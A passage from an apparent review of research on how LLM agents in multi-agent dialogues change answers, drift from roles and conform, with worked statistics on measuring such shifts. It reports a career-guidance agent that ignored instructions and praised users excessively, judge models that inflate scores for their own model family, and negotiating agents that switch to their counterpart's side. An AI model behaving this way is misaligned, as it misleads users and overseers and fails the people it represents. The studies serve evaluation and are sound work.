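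Their test case is an invented seven-year-old girl who suddenly develops severe obsessive behaviour and separation anxiety after an infection. Doctors disagree about such cases. Some diagnose PANDAS, in which a reaction to streptococcal bacteria causes the symptoms. PANS is a broader label for sudden cases, including those with other triggers. GPT-4o plays a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist, and the girl visits them in turn. Each visit goes like this:

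1. The doctor reads the shared medical record and any private observations for that visit.
2. The doctor talks with a moderator, usually the girl's parent, who describes the symptoms and questions the doctor's reasoning.
3. The doctor adds a summary, a diagnosis and a plan to the record, where later doctors can read them.
4. A "LabAgent" releases hidden test results, but only for tests that the plan includes.
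5. The harness pauses the simulation and asks the doctor for a private belief, which stays out of the record.

During a pause, a researcher can replay a visit or change what comes next. The tool has seven controls: background documents, access to the record, the belief question, the order of visits, laboratory results, the doctor's persona or tone, and instructions to reflect on conflicting evidence.

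The role prompts produced different opinions about the same girl. The neurologist considered infections too common to prove a cause, while the rheumatologist found an infectious cause plausible because other infections have similar after-effects. The psychiatrist thought she had ordinary obsessive-compulsive disorder. When Moore and colleagues asked why the psychiatrist had not ordered a test for streptococcus, it replied, "Because we don't do strep tests. That is done by a pediatrician."

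#### In character and out of character

Moore and colleagues asked the paediatrician about its belief in two ways. In one, they asked an in-character question about whether an infection had triggered the illness, with answers such as "skeptical", "neutral" and "believes". In the other, they asked for ten possible diagnoses and the most likely one. Asking for diagnoses seemed to loosen the cautious persona, although the role prompt had not changed, and the researchers called this "Sherlock mode". They also tried a prompt that combined the two approaches.

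| Visit | In character | In character, with a bulletin | Out of character | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sceptical | Sceptical | Viral sore throat | Sceptical |
| 2 | Sceptical | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 3 | Sceptical | Neutral | PANS | Sceptical |
| 10 | Sceptical | Neutral | PANDAS | Sceptical |
| 15 | Neutral | Believes | PANDAS | Believes |

The clearest gap is at visit 10. Out of character, the paediatrician names PANDAS as the most likely diagnosis, which implies an infection, but in character it is still sceptical of one. The gap at visit 2 means less, because PANS can have other triggers. The published version, *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2026), describes the out-of-character answer as the model's internal diagnostic state, but it is just an answer to a different question. A doctor can consider one diagnosis likelier than nine others and still doubt it.

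#### What changed when evidence arrived

The girl's condition worsened and a throat culture came back positive for streptococcus, but the paediatrician in the baseline run had only reached "neutral" by visit 15. Moore and colleagues then gave every agent an invented bulletin in which the American Academy of Pediatrics recognised the syndrome as a research focus. With this bulletin, the paediatrician was neutral by visit 3 and convinced by visit 15. The neurologist did not change its position and kept citing a 2008 study as a refutation, though Moore and colleagues say the study doesn't support that claim.

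Other documents and prompts had little effect, and Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents respond to authority as well as content. They may be right, but the paediatrician's role prompt instructs it to follow that academy's guidance, so the agent may just have been following its prompt. Testing an unsigned copy of the bulletin would have helped to separate the two explanations. The paper also describes the bulletin inconsistently, and in the stronger description the bulletin states outright that an infection can trigger the symptoms.

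Beliefs changed most reliably when the parent or a prompt made an agent address a contradiction. Early notes in the record had a lasting influence even after later evidence contradicted them, but hiding the notes weakened that influence.

In another experiment, Moore and colleagues tested all six possible orders of the three specialists, with visits to the paediatrician in between, and ran each order three times. They scored belief in an infection from 0 to 10. Scores generally rose with more visits, but among the first visits to each specialist, only the one to the rheumatologist raised the paediatrician's score significantly. They also report that omitting the rheumatologist kept belief lower, but every order included the rheumatologist, so this comparison apparently uses visits before the rheumatologist's turn.

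The order of visits can affect the evidence each doctor sees, as well as the order of opinions. Moore and colleagues point out that a specialist who comes early may request a test whose result every later doctor sees. The paediatrician could therefore be responding to the rheumatologist's view, the laboratory results, or just a longer record.

Reproducibility is also limited. The program stores each reply and reuses it whenever the same prompt comes up, which reproduces one run exactly but doesn't show how often a fresh run would end the same way. Moore and colleagues don't report how many runs they used for the beliefs in the table, so a change from "sceptical" to "neutral" at one visit could be chance.

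### Removing or exchanging one role

Deleting a critic removes its instructions, its facts and all the text it would have written, and it may also change the other agents' later messages. This problem was extreme in the Superego comparison, since the two detective stories had different plots. Replacing one role with another keeps more of the dialogue the same.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) describes a way to measure a behavioural shift using stored debates between two agents. At a chosen turn, one agent receives a private instruction to oppose the other's main conclusion. The other then replies without extra instruction, and the debate stops. Everything before the chosen turn is identical to the original, so any difference in the reply must come from the new message or from random word choice. But the new message may differ from the old one in tone, length and quality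 as well as in disagreement.

Jang and colleagues isolated the effect of an argument's stated source by changing only its label. Agents read the same counter-argument attributed to another participant, an expert, themselves or no one. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. Because the text was the same, its quality can't explain the difference. But this method can't show how much better or worse a real partner's argument would have been.

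### Varying several conditions at once

A *factorial design* includes every combination of the conditions under study. With two conditions that are each either absent (0) or present (1), there are four combinations. If *y*<sub>10</sub> is the average result with only the first condition present, the *interaction* is

(*y*<sub>11</sub> − *y*<sub>01</sub>) − (*y*<sub>10</sub> − *y*<sub>00</sub>),

the effect of the first condition when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. If a critic changes 30% of answers under one role prompt and 10% under another, the average of 20% describes neither.

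Jang and colleagues used a 2 × 3 design to study starting positions. An agent's position came either from its own survey answer or from real population figures, and the prompt left it unstated, restated it in one line or had the agent argue for it. When the position was unstated, about half of the agents changed sides, whichever source it came from. Because the design varied both factors, it could show that restating the position greatly reduced movement for both sources.

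Moore and colleagues changed one control at a time, so they can't tell whether the bulletin would have worked as well after a different sequence of doctors. A factorial design doesn't help if the researcher only averages across its conditions, as in the eight-condition study of the Psychodynamic Model. Such a design also needs more data. Detecting an interaction of ten points in a 2 × 2 design takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting a simple difference of ten points, because all four averages contain sampling error.

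### Three measures and a worked example

The *flip rate* is the share of agents whose second private answer differs from their first. Some researchers define it more narrowly. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) counts only changes between right and wrong answers, which excludes a switch from one wrong answer to another.

*Net movement towards the partner's view* takes direction into account. If *T* agents move to the partner's answer, *L* agents leave it and there are *N* in total, it equals (*T* − *L*) / *N*. *Total variation distance* compares whole distributions, and can serve as the distance *D* in Richter and colleagues' test. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is half the sum, over all answers, of the absolute difference in probability:

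TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ<sub>*a*</sub> |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no answers in common.

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent recommends plan A, B or C in each of 200 separate runs. The harness then continues each run in two ways from the same first answer. In one, it repeats the question immediately, and in the other it repeats the question after a dialogue with a partner that always argues for B.

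| Invented results from 200 runs | First answer | Asked again, no dialogue | Asked after dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 120 | 116 | 84 |
| Plan B (partner's view) | 50 | 52 | 92 |
| Plan C | 30 | 32 | 24 |
| Changed answer | – | 32 | 64 |
| Moved to B | – | 12 | 50 |
| Left B | – | 10 | 8 |

The flip rate after dialogue is 64/200, or 32%. But agents also changed 16% of their answers without any dialogue, so the dialogue accounts for an increase of only 16 points. Net movement towards B is (50 − 8)/200 = 21% with dialogue and (12 − 10)/200 = 1% without, a difference of 20 points. The total variation distance between the two sets of second answers is

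½ (|0.42 − 0.58| + |0.46 − 0.26| + |0.12 − 0.16|) = 0.20.

The share choosing B is more than four standard errors higher after dialogue than without it, so this is a behavioural shift. Total variation distance needs its own baseline, because two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly. A researcher can shuffle the condition labels many times, recalculate the distance each time and count how often it is at least as large as the observed distance.

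Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, made the same kind of subtraction with real agents. They gave five GPT-4o agents thousands of multiple-choice questions and selected 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. Each agent then answered again under three conditions. It changed its answer in 37.0% of cases when alone, 46.9% after seeing the others' answers, and 50.6% after seeing their reasoning as well. The rate for agents answering alone depends heavily on the model. It was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus.

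The others' answers therefore raised GPT-4o's flip rate by a net of about 10 points. In 1,094 of the 5,200 cases, the agent changed its answer only when it could see the others' answers, and in 581 it changed only when it reconsidered alone. Among answers that the agent had kept when reconsidering alone, Hao and colleagues found that 29.3% changed to another agent's answer. Some of these changes may still be noise, since an unstable answer can stay the same in one call by chance and change in the next.

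The wording of the control also affects how many answers change. Asking GPT-4o to answer again changed 8.8% of its answers to a set of hard science questions, while asking it to reconsider changed 16.7%. If the dialogue ends with a request to reconsider, the control should end with the same request.

### Differences that are not shifts

Some studies compare a single run with a critic to a single run without one. In Hao and colleagues' repeated trials, identical calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of pairs, so two runs can easily differ even when the critic has no effect. Lowering the randomness of the model's word choice doesn't reliably solve this. The agents in the study's main experiment used the lowest randomness setting and still disagreed with one another on more than a thousand questions.

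Adding a critic also lengthens the prompt, which may itself affect the model's answer. Hao and colleagues had another agent assert a wrong answer, and GPT-4o adopted it 64.8% of the time. The rate rose to 78.2% when they added about 130 tokens of text that resembled reasoning but did not help solve the problem. They had chosen cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are not typical, and they note that the addition changed both the length and the content of the prompt. The same addition lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate from 23.8% to 11.8%, so no standard correction for length would work for both models. A better control is to put neutral text of equal length in the same place, and *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) used filler this way when testing an agent's own reasoning.

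The wording of a question can reveal what is being tested. Ask WhAI's in-character question mentions an infection, so the expected answer is fairly obvious after a bulletin about infections. The list of ten diagnoses avoids this, but its answers are harder to compare. Asking a question early can also make the agent stick to its first answer if that answer stays in its prompt, as Jang and colleagues' one-line restatements suggest. The harness should therefore discard the private exchange before the dialogue continues. Researchers can also hide the important question among others and, in some runs, ask it only at the end.

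Making more comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons keeps the overall chance below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Who Convinced Whom?* uses this procedure. Where it screens many candidates, it selects them on half of the questions and confirms them on the other half.

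### How far to trust a judge model

Judge models add errors of their own. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human ratings of 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, and people chose it 60.2% of the time. For overall quality, this gap was 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, and it disappeared when the lengths were similar. Longer responses also differ in content, so length may not be the whole cause.

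The judges also often favoured related models. In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge's preference for that model's responses was 5.2 to 11.0 points too high. Swapping the order of the two responses changed about a third of the verdicts on average, though the most consistent judges kept about 87% of theirs.

Adding more judges or asking them to explain their verdicts doesn't necessarily help. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, and their majority vote did no better than the best judge alone. When a verdict was wrong, human readers could infer that wrong verdict from 87% of the judges' explanations, so the explanations supported the mistakes. The human ratings are also imperfect, because only one person rated each pair before a second person reviewed it.

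A judge model may prefer answers from its own family because they are better. To separate quality from favouritism, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four families of open models assess answers from all four, making 9,312 judgments, and compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Every family did better with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The more obvious method, comparing how one judge treats different families, had put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. With quality held constant, both had a bias of 7.6 points.

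The judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed. A judge that picks its preferred answer with the same probability *p* in either order will reverse itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so it must often have chosen by position.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own answers. Newer models can also favour their own work. GPT-6-sol scored the reasoning in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while judges from other model families scored it at 1.95, so Jang and colleagues did not use GPT-6-sol as a judge. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference for any of three answer-writing models.

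A judge's bias matters mainly if it differs between the two conditions being compared. If the judge overrates every answer by the same amount, the error cancels out. But if a critic makes the actor write longer answers, a judge biased towards length will rate them higher, even though people might see no improvement. When agents choose from fixed options, a simple program can count the answers without a judge.

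### A minimal protocol for a ten-point shift

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a partner's arguments move an agent to the partner's answer.

1. Choose one outcome and one main comparison in advance. Here, the outcome is the share of agents whose final private answer matches the partner's.
2. Collect 389 different questions with fixed options, and shuffle the options. Get the agent's first private answer to each, and assign the partner a different one.
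3. Continue each run twice from the same point. In one version, the partner argues for its answer. In the other, the agent writes the same number of turns but reads neutral text of the same length.
4. Ask for the final private answer in a separate call, with identical wording in both versions.
5. Count the answers with a program. If the task needs a judge, use one from an unrelated family, hide the condition, try both orders and check a sample against human ratings.
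6. Report the difference with a 95% confidence interval, along with every other comparison made.

The sample size comes from the standard formula for comparing two shares, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each condition needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

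Chance variation is greatest when the shares are near 50%. With 45% and 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01 = 388.1, or 389 runs per condition and 778 in total. If the researcher expects a rise from 16% to 26%, 257 runs per condition are enough. With five main comparisons and a threshold of 1% for each, the 389 runs per condition in the first example increase to 579.

The formula treats the two groups as independent. Using the same questions in both usually makes the comparison more precise, so 389 is a cautious figure. Agents in the same conversation influence one another, so five of them don't count as five runs. Five repetitions of one question also don't count as five questions. A researcher with a single case, like the girl in Ask WhAI, could run it 389 times under each condition, but would learn only about that case. Moore and colleagues paid about $0.69 for a simulation of 15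 visits, so 778 such simulations would cost about $540.

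## Conditions under which the agents' outputs shift

Agents built on models from several developers tend to move closer together in conversation than people do, and they sometimes slip out of their assigned roles. There is less evidence on the effects of speaking order and instruction wording, and much of it comes from a single model. Jang and colleagues used a control in which they repeated a private question with no conversation in between. Most of these studies lack that control, so their figures include some changes that would have happened without the conversation.

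### The partners' opinions

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave agents nationalities and had them discuss international relations. All the agents used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now an old model. The questions came from international opinion polls, so the researchers could exclude agents whose first answers did not fit their country. Each group went through four steps:

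1. Five agents answer a poll question privately.
2. They discuss it, while a chat manager picks who speaks. Some groups have instructions to debate and defend their opinions, and others to collaborate.
3. When any agent asks to stop, the manager summarises the discussion and reports a group answer.
4. Each agent answers privately again.

Baltaji and colleagues looked for three failures. In *conformity*, which they define narrowly, an agent expresses its teammates' opinion during the discussion but gives a different answer in private both before and after. In *confabulation*, an agent's final private answer is one that nobody gave at the start or proposed during the discussion. In *impersonation*, an agent claims a nationality other than its own.

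The table shows how many agents had changed their private answer after a debate.

| Split of first answers | Agents in the largest camp | Agents alone or in a smaller camp |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 29.0% | – |
| Four against one | 46.4% | 53.5% |
| Three against two | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Three, one and one | 53.9% | 75.8% |
| All five differ | – | 81.2% |

A lone dissenting agent facing four opponents changed its answer only seven percentage points more often than the opponents did. Among people, a lone dissenter is under the most pressure, and a single ally relieves much of it. The agents, however, were least stable when the group held many different opinions. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that a model does not clearly separate its role from the rest of the chat, so each opinion in the prompt influences the answer roughly in proportion to how often it appears.

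Lone dissenters that ended with their original answer had contradicted it in 43% of the opinions they expressed during the debate. In groups that began unanimous, the figure was 71%. The first figure may reflect conformity, but pressure from opponents can't explain the second, because no agent in those groups had started with a different view. The instruction to debate may have created the disagreement. Baltaji and colleagues also acknowledge occasional errors in how the agents summarised the replies.

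Confabulation affected 15.6% of final answers after debates and 8.9% after collaboration, though some of this may be random variation. Impersonation affected 3.1% of messages in debates and 0.3% in collaboration, usually just after a message that mentioned a country from outside the group. The researchers identified impersonation by searching for phrases of the form "As an X agent", so they may have missed subtler cases. Both failures were more common when the agents were told to stand by their own opinions.

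Newer models also converge. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared them with people. They recruited 2,832 Americans and put them in 708 groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement from −2.5 (certainly disagree) to +2.5 (certainly agree). In each of three rounds, they wrote a short post and chatted with a different member of their group, and afterwards they privately rated the statement again. The researchers built an agent for each participant, with that person's demographic details, first rating, reasons and first post in its prompt.

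They measured convergence as the change in the spread of opinion within a group:

ΔSD = SD<sub>final</sub> − SD<sub>initial</sub>,

where SD is the standard deviation of the four ratings. If the ratings start at 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5 and end at 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the standard deviation falls from about 2.1 to 0.5. In the human groups, the average change was close to zero. Groups of agents converged much more, in their public posts and in their private ratings.

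The comparison used seven topics on which scientists broadly agree, such as whether the position of the planets at birth influences personality. A model's training data includes a great deal about astrology, so an agent playing a believer may drift towards what the model would say without that role. The views of four such agents would move closer together even if the agents had no influence on one another. In Jang and colleagues' sealed monologues, groups reached nearly the same balance of opinion without reading one another, which makes this a serious possibility.

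Chuang and colleagues showed that simulated partners make an agent less faithful to the person it simulates. When the agent had the real conversation in its prompt and wrote only the next message, GPT-5 mini's stance differed from the person's by 1.04 points on average. The gap grew to 1.28 points when agents wrote the whole conversation. It also widened for all the other models, including those from Google, Meta and Mistral.

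### The order of speaking

In Baltaji and colleagues' groups, the agent that spoke first had an outsize influence on the group's answer, although less so when opinions were more diverse. First speakers sometimes abandoned their private opinion even in their opening message. Mentioning the other participants' nationalities in the prompt was enough to cause this.

Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, varied the speaking order of three Llama 3.1 8B agents. The agents debated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The researchers had the model answer each question five times and kept the questions that got at least two right and two wrong answers. They could then start a debate with any mixture of right and wrong answers, each supported by the model's own reasons. Every debate ended after 500 tokens of public text,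 and the majority answer counted as the result.

The experiments compared three ways of taking turns. In the fixed order, the agents spoke in rotation and always finished their messages. In the free order, the agents that were not speaking rated how urgently they needed to speak from 0 to 9, and the agent with the highest rating spoke next. The interruptible order used the same ratings, but the harness revealed each message one sentence at a time. A listener could cut in after any sentence, and the harness then discarded the rest of the message. If no agent asked to speak, the turn passed in silence.

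| Starting answers | Vote without debate | Fixed order | Free order | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong, two right | 100% | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| Two wrong, one right | 0%, ignoring ties | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 53% | 59% | 64% |

The vote column and the averages follow from the study's design and are not reported in the paper. They show that when two of the three agents started out right, every form of debate did worse than a vote, though interruptions reduced the harm. When two started out wrong, debate corrected many answers that a vote would have got wrong. If both situations are equally common, as they would be for questions that the model gets right half the time, debate with interruptions beats a vote among three agents by about 14 points. This favours debate more than most of the earlier comparisons with voting do, but it applies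 only to questions on which the model is close to evenly divided.

With 1,000 questions in each condition, the differences of five to six points between free order and interruptions are unlikely to be chance, but their cause is less clear. Listeners wrote a new private assessment after every sentence in the interruptible version, but only after every full message in free order. This private text was exempt from the 500-token limit, so the agents may have benefited from reconsidering more often. A version in which listeners reassess after every sentence but cannot interrupt would separate this effect from that of interrupting.

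The fixed order also always put a wrong agent first, and when two agents were wrong, both spoke before the right one. Kimura and colleagues did not test a fixed order that began with a right agent, so part of the free order's advantage may come from not always having a wrong agent speak first.

Records of individual turns support the idea that timing matters. When two agents started with wrong answers, 15.2% of interruptions changed a listener's answer from wrong to right, and 7.1% changed it from right to wrong. Interruptions by agents with the right answer worked best early in the debate. After 300 to 349 tokens, agents with wrong answers were more successful at persuading a listener than agents with right ones.

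Interruptions don't help in every task. In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), a small Llama 3 model was the listener and had to guess the answer in a text version of the drawing game Pictionary. The figures average its results with three different speakers.

| Way of communicating | Success rate | Communication cost |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 74.3% | 346 |
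| No interruptions, concise speaker | 75.3% | 277 |
| Interruptions at random | 71.0% | 360 |
| Interruptions when prompted to judge the moment | 50.0% | 461 |
| Interruptions after training | 74.3% | 262 |

The prompted listener did much worse than one that interrupted at random, so it must have interrupted at bad times. Training restored the success rate and reduced the amount of communication, but a concise speaker achieved almost the same without interruptions. Kimura and colleagues' agents also relied on a prompt to judge when to interrupt. Their task may have suited interruptions better, since listeners already had their own answer and could watch for a mistake, while the listener in Pictionary needed more information from the speaker.

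Kimura and colleagues' three conditions differ only in how the agents take turns, and their published prompt gives each agent a name but no personality. Their MMLU results are therefore evidence about turn-taking rather than rudeness, although Live Science's *Scientists made AI agents ruder* linked them to personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness.

### The length of the conversation

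Role drift can go so far that an agent adopts its partner's role. In an example from *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a customer's agent negotiating for a hotel room begins to talk like the hotel, proposing a package that the hotel's agent accepts.

The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between buyers and sellers of hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent had private goals and tools. GPT-4o read each conversation that ended in a deal and identified the first message, if any, in which an agent abandoned its role. Its labels matched those of human annotators in 91% of 150 sampled conversations.

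Echoing occurred with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, at rates from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the type of sale. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 11.5% of conversations, less often than many larger models. Reasoning models averaged 32.8% and other models 37.7%. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference, with rates of 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high effort. Since 93% of conversations ended in a deal, a study that measured only whether deals were completed would have missed the problem.

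Agents playing customers echoed more often than those playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may emphasise the business's side of such conversations, which is also closer to the role of a helpful assistant. A harsh critic or an id is at least as far from that role as a customer is, but they did not test parts like these.

Echoing typically began after seven or more turns, which fits the idea that a role prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. Magee and colleagues observed the same loss of influence when they rewrote the Ego's prompt. But a negotiation has usually reached its final stage after that many turns, and buyer and seller may sound more alike when confirming a deal. To separate the effects of length and stage, a researcher could add neutral conversation before the bargaining and check whether the agents then echo earlier in the negotiation.

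A judge can detect an obvious exchange of roles, but gradual drift requires a finer measure. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask an agent the same questions about its persona before the conversation and again after turn *t*. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the drift is

Drift(*t*) = 1 − cos(*E*<sub>0</sub>, *E<sub>t</sub>*),

where *E*<sub>0</sub> and *E<sub>t</sub>* are the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, so identical answers give a drift of 0. The measure can't distinguish an agent that has forgotten who it is from one whose circumstances have changed during the conversation. A character who arrives worried and leaves reassured should answer some questions differently.

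An agent without an assigned role can also change its answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two opposing statements, then asked again after the models had discussed or read about a topic. The models discussed moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests for up to ten rounds, or read about and researched politics. The table shows the share of stated beliefs that changed.

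| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The conversations and the reading used different questions, so the table doesn't show that talking is more persuasive than reading. Geng and colleagues also don't describe a control in which the model simply answered twice. But the judges' verdicts were choices between two options, and chance alone would reverse at most half of those, so GPT-5's 72.7% reversal rate after persuasion must include an effect of the persuader. For the other models, an unknown part of the change could come from unstable answers.

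When Geng and colleagues varied the number of rounds of conversation for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, most of the change in stated beliefs came early, while changes in the models' choices of action kept growing as the conversation continued. When a model read two conservative texts, its beliefs shifted more as it read more, up to 80,000 tokens, whereas with two progressive texts any shift usually came early. Four texts are too few to tell whether their politics or some other difference explains this.

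### A model talking to a copy of itself

When both agents use the same model, each reads text that resembles its own, and the exchange could strengthen any habit they share. In the best-known example, described in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report published with the model), Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them hardly any instructions. The conversations nearly always turned to consciousness, and later tended to fill with mutual gratitude and spiritual language. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

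The conversations had no task to keep them on a subject, so pairing Claude with a copy of itself may not have been the main cause of the drift. Pairing Claude with a different model under the same instructions would help test this. A reflective system gives its agents a question and a limited number of turns, which leaves less room for drift.

An earlier paper, *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024), reports a different outcome. Agents played a game that involved discussing diets, and when GPT-4 agents read replies from other GPT-4 agents, the quality of their conversation quickly broke down. The researchers had a second model, Llama 2, handle some of the conversation, which helped somewhat. They give no measurements of the problem or the improvement, and both models are now old.

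Luo and Laban paired GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine combinations, with one model playing a client who has a persona and the other responding. Each persona took part in ten conversations, and the researchers measured how similar the client's side was across them. When GPT-4o mini played both roles, the average distance between conversations by the same persona was 0.09. When it played the client and DeepSeek-V3.2 responded, the average was 0.34. Conversations by different personas were about 0.5 apart in every pairing.

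Luo and Laban conclude that personas are more consistent when both sides use the same model, but their results also show that the responder mattered a great deal. On a standard measure of how clearly the personas form separate clusters, where 1 is the best possible score, GPT-4o mini paired with itself scored 0.60. Other models playing the client scored higher when GPT-4o mini responded. Using GPT-4o mini as the responder may therefore make personas more consistent whichever model plays the client.

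High similarity across ten conversations could mean that the client kept to its persona, or that the pair kept repeating itself. A system that needs varied objections from its critics might do better with the less predictable pairing.

### The kind of instruction

A role prompt can also fail when the agent's partner is a person. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) audits a reflection agent from a randomised trial of career guidance. The participants, mostly in their twenties, spent four days choosing a career goal, an obstacle to work on, three concrete steps and a vision of their future. Some did this in conversation with GPT-4o, and others answered nearly the same questions on a static form.

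The researchers ran the trial twice in 2025, first with students and then with a national online sample, and rewrote the agent's prompt between the runs. The audit covered all 17,930 conversation turns from both runs. Two people coded a sample, and the researchers tested two language models against those codes and used them to label the rest.

| Instruction | Run in which it applied | What the agent did |
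|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | Complied in 72% of replies |
| End the session in the prescribed way | Both | Complied in 97% and 98% of sessions |
| Ask only one question at a time | First | Asked for two or more answers in 39% of turns |
| Obtain at least 15 responses per session | First | Complied in 7% of sessions |
| Do not overdo praise, or validate automatically | Both, in different words | Praised or reassured in 84% of turns, then 52% |
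| Ask gently challenging questions | Second | Challenged the user in 1.2% of turns |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules whose results anyone can check and ignored rules about manner. But the agent also broke two rules that could be checked by counting, one in 39% of its turns and the other in 93% of sessions. A numerical rule therefore makes violations easier to see but doesn't prevent them. The fall in praise suggests that firmer wording may have had some effect, although the participants changed at the same time as the prompt.

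The most striking result is that the rate of challenges was almost the same with and without an instruction to challenge. Under the first prompt, which lacked the instruction, it was 1.1%. More than half of the second group never received a challenge. The two human coders often disagreed about what counted as one (a kappa of 0.34), so the exact rate is uncertain, but any reasonable count would be very low. A reflective system that relies on a critic's role prompt could also produce few challenges without anyone noticing.

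The agent followed even the two-sentence limit on replies less often as a session went on. Early on, 82% of its replies kept to the limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did. The agent had the most trouble with the activity that required three steps with four details each, where it often packed several questions into one reply.

#### Conversation against journaling

Participants benefited from both formats day by day, and the two groups wrote about the same amount. But in the second run, those who had talked to the agent were slightly less committed to their career plans than those who had written on the form, and had slightly more doubts and a weaker sense of purpose. They were also a little more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options. All these differences were small, with standardised effects of 0.13 or less. For a programme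 meant to help people settle on a plan, the form was cheaper and did at least as well.

Nepal and colleagues looked for a cause in the conversations. Participants whom the agent more often asked to make a decision had more doubts at the end, even after adjusting for their initial doubts (a standardised effect of 0.25). Praise did not seem to be responsible. Some participants received it in a quarter of the agent's turns and others in three-quarters, and those who received more did not fare worse.

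The form presented each decision once and accepted whatever the person wrote. The agent almost always asked again when someone did not give it a decision. Just over half of these repeated requests led to a commitment, and those commitments were the most weakly worded in the study, scoring 3.8 on a five-point certainty scale compared with about 4.3 for the others.

This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Undecided people received more repeated requests, and their indecision may also explain why they ended up doubtful. Of the 32 links tested, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It is based on data from 107 people, and in the smaller first run it was weaker and not statistically significant. A trial could test the explanation by randomly assigning some users an agent that asks for each decision only once.

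### What has reduced the shifts

To reduce echoing, Shekkizhar and colleagues added instructions that the customer's agent represents only the customer and is not responsible for the hotel's revenue. This reduced echoing but did not eliminate it. Targeted use of structured responses, in which an agent must fill in a set format instead of replying freely, lowered the rate to 9%.

Luo and Laban substantially reduced drift in the three models they tested by changing how their harness labels messages. A chat model receives a transcript in which each message is labelled as its own or its partner's. If two agents receive the same labelled transcript, one of them may treat its partner's words as its own. The harness therefore stores each message under the speaker's fixed name and relabels it as "self" or "partner" for whichever agent speaks next. After this change, no echoing remained in a human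 check. Labels are unlikely to be the only cause of echoing, because Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents each kept their own version of the conversation and still echoed. But relabelling takes almost no extra work, so it is a sensible first step.

To reduce convergence, Chuang and colleagues trained models further on the human conversations. One method had the model imitate the messages people wrote. Another, called *direct preference optimisation*, taught it to prefer a person's message to its own. Both brought the convergence of Llama 3.1 8B agents much closer to that of people, although the training covered only single messages. In conversations written entirely by agents, on topics not in the training data, the average gap between the agent's stance and the person's fell from 1.68 points to 1.47 with imitation and 1.36 with preference training. On topics from the training data but with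 new groups of people, imitation did not reduce the gap, while preference training reduced it from 1.65 to 1.36.

This remedy suits a simulation of public opinion, where agents should disagree as much as people do. It could harm a system that solves arithmetic problems, where agents with wrong answers should switch to the right one.

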